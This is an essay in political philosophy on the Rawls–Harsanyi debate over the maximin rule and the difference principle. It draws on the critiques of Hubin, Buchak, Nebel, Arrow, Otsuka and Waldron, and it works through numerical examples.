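In section 31 of the *Restatement*, Rawls discusses a utilitarian reading of his own argument, and credits the question to the philosopher Allan Gibbard. A figure shows a utility curve with a sharp bend at the guaranteeable level. The curve drops steeply below that level, which is why the parties find the alternatives intolerable, and is nearly flat above it, which is why they care little about doing better. Parties with such a curve could aim at the highest average utility and still choose the two principles.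 Restricting a few people's liberties might sometimes produce a larger total, but such cases would be so hard to identify reliably that adopting the two principles outright would be simpler and more practical.

Rawls is willing to call the curve a utility function but denies that this makes his theory utilitarian. He says the function represents the needs of citizens conceived as free and equal, and is not based on what people actually prefer. Any conception of justice could be expressed as maximizing "a suitably doctored utility function", so being able to express his this way is trivial.

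Harsanyi is right that the maximin rule adds nothing once the curve has this shape, and Rawls more or less admits this when he calls the rule a useful heuristic that the parties could do without. But Rawls has a point too, because Harsanyi averages people's own utilities, and these may not bend where Rawls's curve does. Some people would give up their vote for a large enough income, and Rawls will not let the principles of justice depend on how many such people there are.

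### How much is enough?

The flat part of the curve represents the second condition. Rawls's guaranteeable level is what a society governed by his two principles would secure, not a subsistence level set by nature, and much of *A Theory of Justice* argues that such a society would be workable and reasonably efficient. Section 33 of the *Restatement* adds a political reason. If the basic liberties depend on a calculation of social interests, every change in circumstances gives people an occasion to fight over them again. A constitution that settles these liberties once and for all removes the fear that the next majority will reopen the question of which religions to tolerate.

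The most detailed criticism is Hubin's *Minimizing Maximin* (1980), which starts by strengthening Rawls's argument. An option is dominant if it is at least as good as every other in all circumstances and better in some. Hubin calls an option quasi-dominant if it is at least roughly as good as every other in all circumstances and vastly better in some. Choosing such an option is sensible as long as the circumstances in which it is vastly better are not too unlikely.

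He then converts Rawls's gain-and-loss table into utilities on the assumption that anything above 5 adds very little:

| | *c*₁ | *c*₂ | *c*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d*₁ | −7 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| *d*₂ | −8 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| *d*₃ | 5 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

The third decision is now quasi-dominant. If *c*₂ and *c*₃ are equally likely, it also has the highest expected utility unless the chance of *c*₁ is below about 2.6 per cent. That threshold was 21 per cent when the entries were sums of money. Someone with only a vague idea of the probabilities could reasonably choose the third decision, as Harsanyi would expect.

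Hubin doubts that the original position looks like this. He thinks Rawls needs primary goods to have "geometrically diminishing" utility above the minimum, so that each increase is worth at least as much as all later increases put together. Most Americans are well above any reasonable minimum, yet they regard a $5,000 raise as more than slightly better than a $500 one. Rawls could set the minimum so high that further gains would be negligible, but then a society with moderately scarce resources might not be able to provide it for everyone. If he sets it low enough to guarantee to everyone, people will still care a good deal about having more.

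However, Hubin asks for more than the argument requires, which is only that all that could be gained above the minimum be small compared with what could be lost below it. A $5,000 raise can be worth ten times as much as a $500 one while both are trivial next to losing one's freedom of conscience. So the second condition is plausible when the parties compare secure liberties with the chance of greater wealth.

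It is much less plausible when the liberties are safe and only income is at stake, and here Hubin's objection succeeds. He also points out that Rawls breaks ties between worst positions by comparing the next-worst, and so ranks payoffs of 5, 6 and 8 above payoffs of 5, 5 and 36. If 5 is enough, the difference between 5 and 6 cannot justify giving up 28. The maximin rule is also not the only way to secure a minimum. Hubin cites R. M. Hare's suggestion that the parties could guarantee the minimum and maximize utility above it.

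### Importance or a taste for gambling?

Harsanyi uses the measure of utility introduced by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derive a person's utilities from her choices among gambles. Rawls objects that these utilities reflect attitudes to risk, which should not influence principles of justice. If people's choices among gambles fit −1/*x* better than ln *x*, Harsanyi's rule counts the more equal of the two societies above as the just one. On Rawls's view, this might be only because its people are averse to risk.

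Harsanyi replies in section 7 of his 1975 paper that utility numbers measure how important goals are to a person, and that risky choices are only evidence of that importance. If a man pays $5 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000, Harsanyi infers that he attaches at least 1,000 times as much utility to $1,000 as to $5. The man accepts bad odds because he badly needs a large sum and would hardly miss a small one. Similarly, someone who would take serious risks to get a university education shows how much she wants it, and Harsanyi sees nothing wrong with a conception of justice that takes this into account.

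The inference is valid if the man maximizes expected utility, but Buchak has a theory on which he need not. She separates how much a person values the outcomes from how she weighs the better possibilities against the worse ones. A risk function *r* takes the probability of doing at least a certain amount better and gives the weight that this improvement receives. For an option with two possible outcomes, a worse one *w* and a better one *b* with a probability of *p*, the risk-weighted expected utility is

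*u*(*w*) + *r*(*p*)[*u*(*b*) − *u*(*w*)].

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an improvement with an even chance of occurring gets a weight of only one quarter. If *r*(*p*) is 0 for every probability below 1, the rule becomes the maximin rule. The buyer of the lottery ticket might value every dollar equally and have the risk function √*p*. A chance of 1 in 1,000 then gets a weight of about 0.032, so the ticket is worth about $32 to him, well above its $5 price. We cannot tell from his purchase alone whether Harsanyi's explanation or this one is correct.

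Applying the formula to the two societies shows how the two sources of caution combine. With linear utility and *r*(*p*) = *p*², the richer society scores 10 + ¼ × 90 = 32.5 and the more equal one scores 20 + ¼ × 20 = 25. The richer society would score higher for any *r*(½) above 1/7. With logarithmic utility and the same risk function, the richer society scores about 2.88 and the more equal one about 3.17, although ordinary expected utility favoured the richer one. The two functions together reverse the result, though neither is especially extreme.

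Buchak's rule also handles the flight to Chicago better than the maximin rule does, because it lets the passenger fly when the chance of a crash is small enough. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and the utilities used earlier, she flies if that chance is below about 0.5 per cent, which makes her more cautious than Harsanyi, whose threshold is 1 per cent.

Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that when the effects of a policy are uncertain, Buchak's method can go against the unanimous preferences of rational individuals and can recommend choices that guarantee a worse distribution. The following example of a guaranteed worse distribution is not Nebel's. A fair coin determines the utilities of a society's two members under each of two policies, P and Q:

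| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 10 | 20, 20 |
| Q | 8, 15 | 19, 19 |

With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a distribution between two people is worth the lower utility plus a quarter of the difference. P is worth 10 and Q 9.75 after heads, and P is worth 20 and Q 19 after tails, so P has the better distribution however the coin lands. But someone behind the veil does not know which person she is or how the coin will land. Q gives her equal chances of 8, 15, 19 and 19, which have a risk-weighted value of about 12.9. P gives her an even chance of 10 or 20, which is worth 12.5, so she chooses Q.

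This is a serious problem for Buchak's attempt to derive a principle of distribution from choices behind the veil. Neither Harsanyi's rule nor the maximin rule has this problem, because a policy with the higher average after heads and after tails also has the higher average over all four possibilities, and the same is true of the minimum.

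## Does the difference principle depend on the maximin rule?

In section 3 of his 1975 paper, Harsanyi argues that the difference principle follows from the maximin rule. Someone who follows the rule in the original position must judge every institution as if she were sure to be its worst-off member, as the difference principle requires. So if the principle has absurd results, the parties should not have used the rule. Harsanyi concludes that Rawls's theory is fundamentally wrong, since the maximin rule and the difference principle are its most basic principles.

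Rawls might have other grounds for the difference principle even if the maximin rule is a mistake. The link between the rule and the principle is also weaker than Harsanyi assumes, because the parties choose a principle without knowing what kind of society they live in. Suppose a poor society can give its worst-off member no more than 5, while a rich one can give its two members either 8 and 9 or 6 and 30. In the rich society, the difference principle selects 8 and 9. A rival principle that maximizes the average, provided nobody falls below 5, selects 6 and 30. If both principles select the same distribution in the poor society, the worst outcome under either is 5, and the maximin rule ranks the principles equally. Rawls needs his tie-breaker, which compares the next-worst positions, to reach the difference principle.

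### Patients, students and a costly treatment

Harsanyi describes a society of one doctor and two patients with pneumonia, with only enough antibiotic to treat one patient. One patient is otherwise healthy. The other has terminal cancer, and the antibiotic would extend his life by several months. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient because he is less fortunate, while utilitarianism and common sense give it to the otherwise healthy patient because he would benefit more.

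This case is a weaker objection than Harsanyi thinks, because he identifies the worst-off patient before anyone gets the drug. But the difference principle compares how people fare under each arrangement, and whoever goes without the drug dies of pneumonia. If an immediate death is equally bad for either patient, the worst positions are tied. Under the tie-breaker, which Harsanyi describes in a footnote, we then compare a full recovery with a few extra months, so the healthier patient gets the drug.

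His second case avoids this problem. Two people have all they need materially, and society has a surplus that it cannot divide between them. Society can use the surplus to teach higher mathematics to one, who has exceptional talent and longs to learn, or to give remedial training to the other, who has a severe intellectual disability and might learn to tie his shoelaces. The second person is worse off whoever gets the surplus, so under the difference principle society should train him.

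In the third case, an extremely expensive treatment would very slightly improve the condition of one disabled person in a large society. Society could afford it only by denying some of its most brilliant members a higher education. The difference principle requires the treatment, no matter how many students would lose their education or how much they want it.

Rawls could reply that Harsanyi uses the wrong measure. The difference principle compares people's shares of primary goods, and in its simplest form, which Rawls uses in section 36 of the *Restatement*, it covers only income and wealth. By that measure the disabled person may not be the worst-off, and learning to tie his shoelaces would not change his share.

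The economist Kenneth Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, points out a problem with this reply. At the time, a haemophiliac needed about $4,000 worth of treatment a year to be roughly as safe from bleeding as other people, and so was worse off than a healthy person on the same income. If Rawls adds health to the primary goods, he has to say how much wealth makes up for a given amount of ill health, and this raises the same difficulties as comparing people's utilities.

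Rawls defended the priority of the worst-off by appealing to Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means (p. 179). Harsanyi answers that treating someone only as a means would naturally mean using his body or abilities to serve others, without proper concern for his own interests. Society does not do this when it gives a resource to someone who needs it more, if the other person had no prior right to it. And if denying the disabled person a small benefit did treat him only as a means, denying the student a much larger one would do so even more clearly. Arrow adds that Rawls wants the more able to use their talents to benefit the less able, which could also count as using people as means. We therefore cannot use Kant's principle to settle these cases unless we already know whose claim is stronger.

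### A macro principle

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls responds to the medical and educational cases by saying that the criterion does not apply to small-scale questions, such as how a doctor should treat her patients, because it is "a macro not a micro principle". In his postscript, Harsanyi calls this defence "singularly inept" and restates the cases on a larger scale. In one, a country must decide whether scarce medical staff should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. In the other, it must choose between educating several hundred thousand gifted students and several hundred thousand severely disabled people who would benefit only slightly. Harsanyi asks whether Rawls seriously believes that different moral principles apply above some number *x* of people.

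Rawls does not need such a number. Arrow notes that Rawls intends his principles for choosing social institutions, not for each separate decision about who gets what. They therefore do not cover a doctor's choice between two patients. But health services and school systems are institutions, so this distinction does not answer Harsanyi's restated cases. For those, Rawls would have to fall back on measuring people's positions by income and wealth, and he would again face Arrow's objection about the haemophiliac.

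Arrow gives another example, in which medical procedures keep some people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty. Rawls relies here on his claim that the prospects of the better-off and the worst-off rise together. Arrow thinks this claim is clearly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and the top rates of income tax at the same time. He also points out that if everyone's satisfaction did rise together, the difference principle and utilitarianism would recommend the same policies.

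Arrow nevertheless thinks the practical differences between the two are "not great", and that maximin would have unacceptable consequences if the differences were large. Harsanyi agrees about the consequences, but thinks the two already differ greatly in some important cases. Arrow also proves in general that as aversion to risk increases without limit, ranking societies by average utility approaches ranking them by their worst-off members, as the earlier example of two societies' incomes suggested.

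The two sides come closest on taxation. Taxes on high earners pay for transfers to low earners, but if the rate is too high, high earners work so much less that revenue and transfers fall. Under the difference principle, the right rate is the one at which the worst-off do best. Harsanyi accepts maximin as a useful approximation here, because it can be applied without detailed comparisons of utility or knowledge of the exact shape of people's utility functions. If a study based on maximin puts the best top rate at 50 per cent, a utilitarian can infer that the rate should be no higher, and presumably a little lower. But Harsanyi insists that a basic moral principle must be exactly right, so he does not consider maximin's convenience a reason to abandon utilitarianism.

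This concession is larger than Harsanyi makes it sound, since the difference principle mainly regulates income and wealth. Rawls also thinks ease of application is more than a convenience, because citizens must be able to judge whether their institutions are just.

### Separating the liberties from the difference principle

In a 1974 paper, Rawls promises reasons for the difference principle that are "completely independent" of the maximin rule. But he still calls the principle "maximin", which is confusing, and Shenoy and Martin also find this name in his other paper from that year and in one from 1978. In the *Restatement*, he says that the resemblance between the principle and the rule is misleading, and that failing to explain this was a serious fault in *A Theory of Justice*. He grants that Arrow and Harsanyi "not unreasonably" thought his case for the principle rested on a great aversion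 to uncertainty, and says that such an argument would be very weak.

Rawls's remedy is to make two comparisons, which he first sketched in his *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave* (November 1974). The parties first compare his two principles, taken together, with average utility alone. He uses the maximin argument in this comparison and considers the result quite conclusive. But all it shows about the difference principle itself is that the principle gives people enough income and wealth to use their liberties, and other principles might do that as well or better.

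The parties then compare the two principles with restricted utility. Both options secure the liberties and fair opportunity and protect people from severe poverty, so neither has an intolerable outcome. Rawls also leaves out all arguments from probability. In section 27 he says he does not use the maximin guidelines at all in this comparison, but in section 34 he says he is in effect arguing that the second condition holds, that the guaranteeable level is satisfactory. This second description does not help him much, because if the minimum under restricted utility is also satisfactory, the parties have little reason to care about raising it further.

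In the following example, which is not from Rawls, a society has two groups of equal size. The table gives each group's income under four tax policies. Restricted utility includes a social minimum of 15.

| Policy | Less advantaged | More advantaged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Difference principle | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Restricted utility | 18 | 50 | 34 |
| Best for the more advantaged | 12 | 55 | 33.5 |

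Rawls assumes for this comparison that utility rises in proportion to income. If utility instead levels off quickly enough as income grows, a utilitarian will choose the same policy as Rawls. With a utility of −1/*x*² for an income *x*, the third policy still has the highest average utility, but with −1/*x*³ the second policy, which Rawls favors, has the highest.

### The argument from reciprocity

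In section 36, Rawls has the parties start from equal division, because they represent free and equal citizens. Both groups gain by moving to the second policy, so they agree to it. The difference principle is an agreement to stop there, because any further move would benefit one group only by harming the other. Rawls says this is the only point at which the better-off are not better off to the detriment of the worse-off. Under restricted utility, the better-off do gain to the detriment of the worse-off, since they get 50 instead of 30 while the worse-off get 18 instead of 20.

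Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, objects that the parties reach this point first only because Rawls has them consider the policies in a certain order. The policies represent different tax rates, and there is no reason to consider higher rates before lower ones. If the parties compare equal division directly with restricted utility, both groups gain, one going from 10 to 18 and the other from 10 to 50. If they then start from restricted utility, moving to the difference principle would make someone worse off. Otsuka argues that the natural way to repair Rawls's argument leads to restricted utility. He still accepts the difference principle, but defends it by appeal to the moral significance of particular people being better or worse off than they could have been.

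Otsuka's objection defeats the argument from the order of the moves, but Rawls has a better argument. People do not deserve their natural talents, and the more talented already benefit from theirs. Under restricted utility, the less advantaged would have to accept less throughout their lives so that people who already have more can have even more. The more advantaged give up only a further gain under the difference principle, and they still end up with more than anyone else. This is a good reason to give the less advantaged some priority.

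The absolute priority of the worst-off is harder to justify. Suppose tax rates can change gradually and the income of the less advantaged follows a smooth curve. At the top of that curve, a small tax cut barely lowers their income but gives the more advantaged an appreciable gain. Any principle that gave the gains of the more advantaged some fixed weight, however small, would recommend at least a slight cut. Harsanyi's utilitarian makes such a cut by setting the top rate a little below 50 per cent. To rule this out, Rawls needs the moral claim that no gain to the better-off can justify any loss to the worst-off, a claim that does not follow from the parties' ignorance.

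### Public knowledge and stability

Rawls also argues that people learn how to see themselves and one another from their society's publicly known principles. If they see themselves as free and equal and society as a system of cooperation, they will expect the principle of distribution to include some idea of reciprocity. Restricted utility is also hard to check because nobody can easily tell which policy produces the highest average utility, and this uncertainty could cause disputes and mistrust.

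Harsanyi's remarks about taxation support Rawls on this last point. But the advantage is only a matter of degree. Arrow says that economists know too little about how taxes affect incentives, especially for people with high incomes, to draw firm practical conclusions about tax rates. So citizens could also disagree about which policy is best for the worst-off, though they would have only one group's prospects to estimate.

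Rawls's third ground is stability. A principle is stable, in his sense, if people who grow up under it come to support it for its own sake. He concedes that the more advantaged are the most likely to be discontented under the difference principle, since they could gain by changing the terms. He expects them to accept it anyway, because they recognize their good fortune and value the trust that the principle encourages. The less advantaged would find restricted utility harder to accept, because it relies on their sympathy with people who have more. Rawls thinks sympathy is a much weaker motive than our tendency to respond in kind to what others do for us.

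Harsanyi had questioned this kind of psychology in section 12 of his 1975 paper, arguing that no known society has been as public-spirited as the one Rawls describes, except for short periods such as revolutions and very popular wars. In the table, the more advantaged could gain 20 by moving from the difference principle to restricted utility, while the less advantaged could gain only 2 by moving back. On these figures, the temptation to change the terms is greater under the difference principle, and the people who feel it have more power. Rawls replies that powerful people are tempted to violate any principle of justice. That may be so, but it does not show that they would be less tempted to violate his.

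### How high must the minimum be?

In 1971 Rawls suggested that people who set the minimum for restricted utility might be relying on the difference principle without realizing it. If so, restricted utility would not be a real alternative to that principle. In a 1986 article, *John Rawls and the Social Minimum*, Jeremy Waldron answered that the minimum could instead cover the basic needs of a decent human life. In the *Restatement*, Rawls accepts that this shows he was mistaken and revises his argument.

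In the revised argument, Rawls distinguishes two ways the strains of commitment can become excessive. People may become resentful, see themselves as oppressed and be ready to use violence. Or they may withdraw from political society and grow cynical, so that its principles mean nothing to them. Rawls grants that a minimum covering basic needs will prevent resentment but doubts that it will prevent withdrawal. He thinks people will see themselves as full members of society only if the minimum is based on an idea of reciprocity and they can see how the greater advantages of others benefit them.

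Withdrawal is a good reason to set the minimum above basic needs, but not to make it as high as possible. Suppose the less advantaged in the table would withdraw if their income fell below 17. Restricted utility with a minimum of 17 would still recommend incomes of 18 and 50. If they would withdraw below 19, the minimum could be 19, and the more advantaged might still get more than 30. The argument supports the difference principle only if the less advantaged would withdraw at any income below 20.

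Rawls could answer that the reason behind the minimum matters, not the amount. Under the difference principle, society can tell the less advantaged that no other policy would have given them more. Under restricted utility, it can tell them only that their basic needs are met and that everyone does better than under equal division. The first reason is easier to accept, but whether the second would make people withdraw is a psychological question, and Rawls offers no evidence beyond his own judgment that the lower minimum "seems inadequate". He also admits that the two minimums may not differ much in practice.

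In section 40 Rawls says the outcome of this comparison is less clear and decisive than that of the first. He acknowledges that few people expressly endorse the difference principle and that it may have little support in public political culture.

Gaus and Thrasher (2015), in *Rational choice and the original position*, treat the change in Rawls's argument as part of a longer development, in which he began with models of strategic choice, then relied on the maximin rule behind a veil of ignorance, and finally appealed to what is reasonable. They argue that as such models become more abstract, real people may no longer be able to confirm that the principles are rational for them. They see this as a problem for both Rawls and Harsanyi, and suggest that Rawls's early approach may have handled it better. In his later case for the difference principle, Rawls does give real people reasons they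 can offer one another, such as reciprocity and mutual trust. But these reasons would be about as strong for people who knew their own place in society, so the veil of ignorance supports the difference principle far less than it supports the basic liberties.
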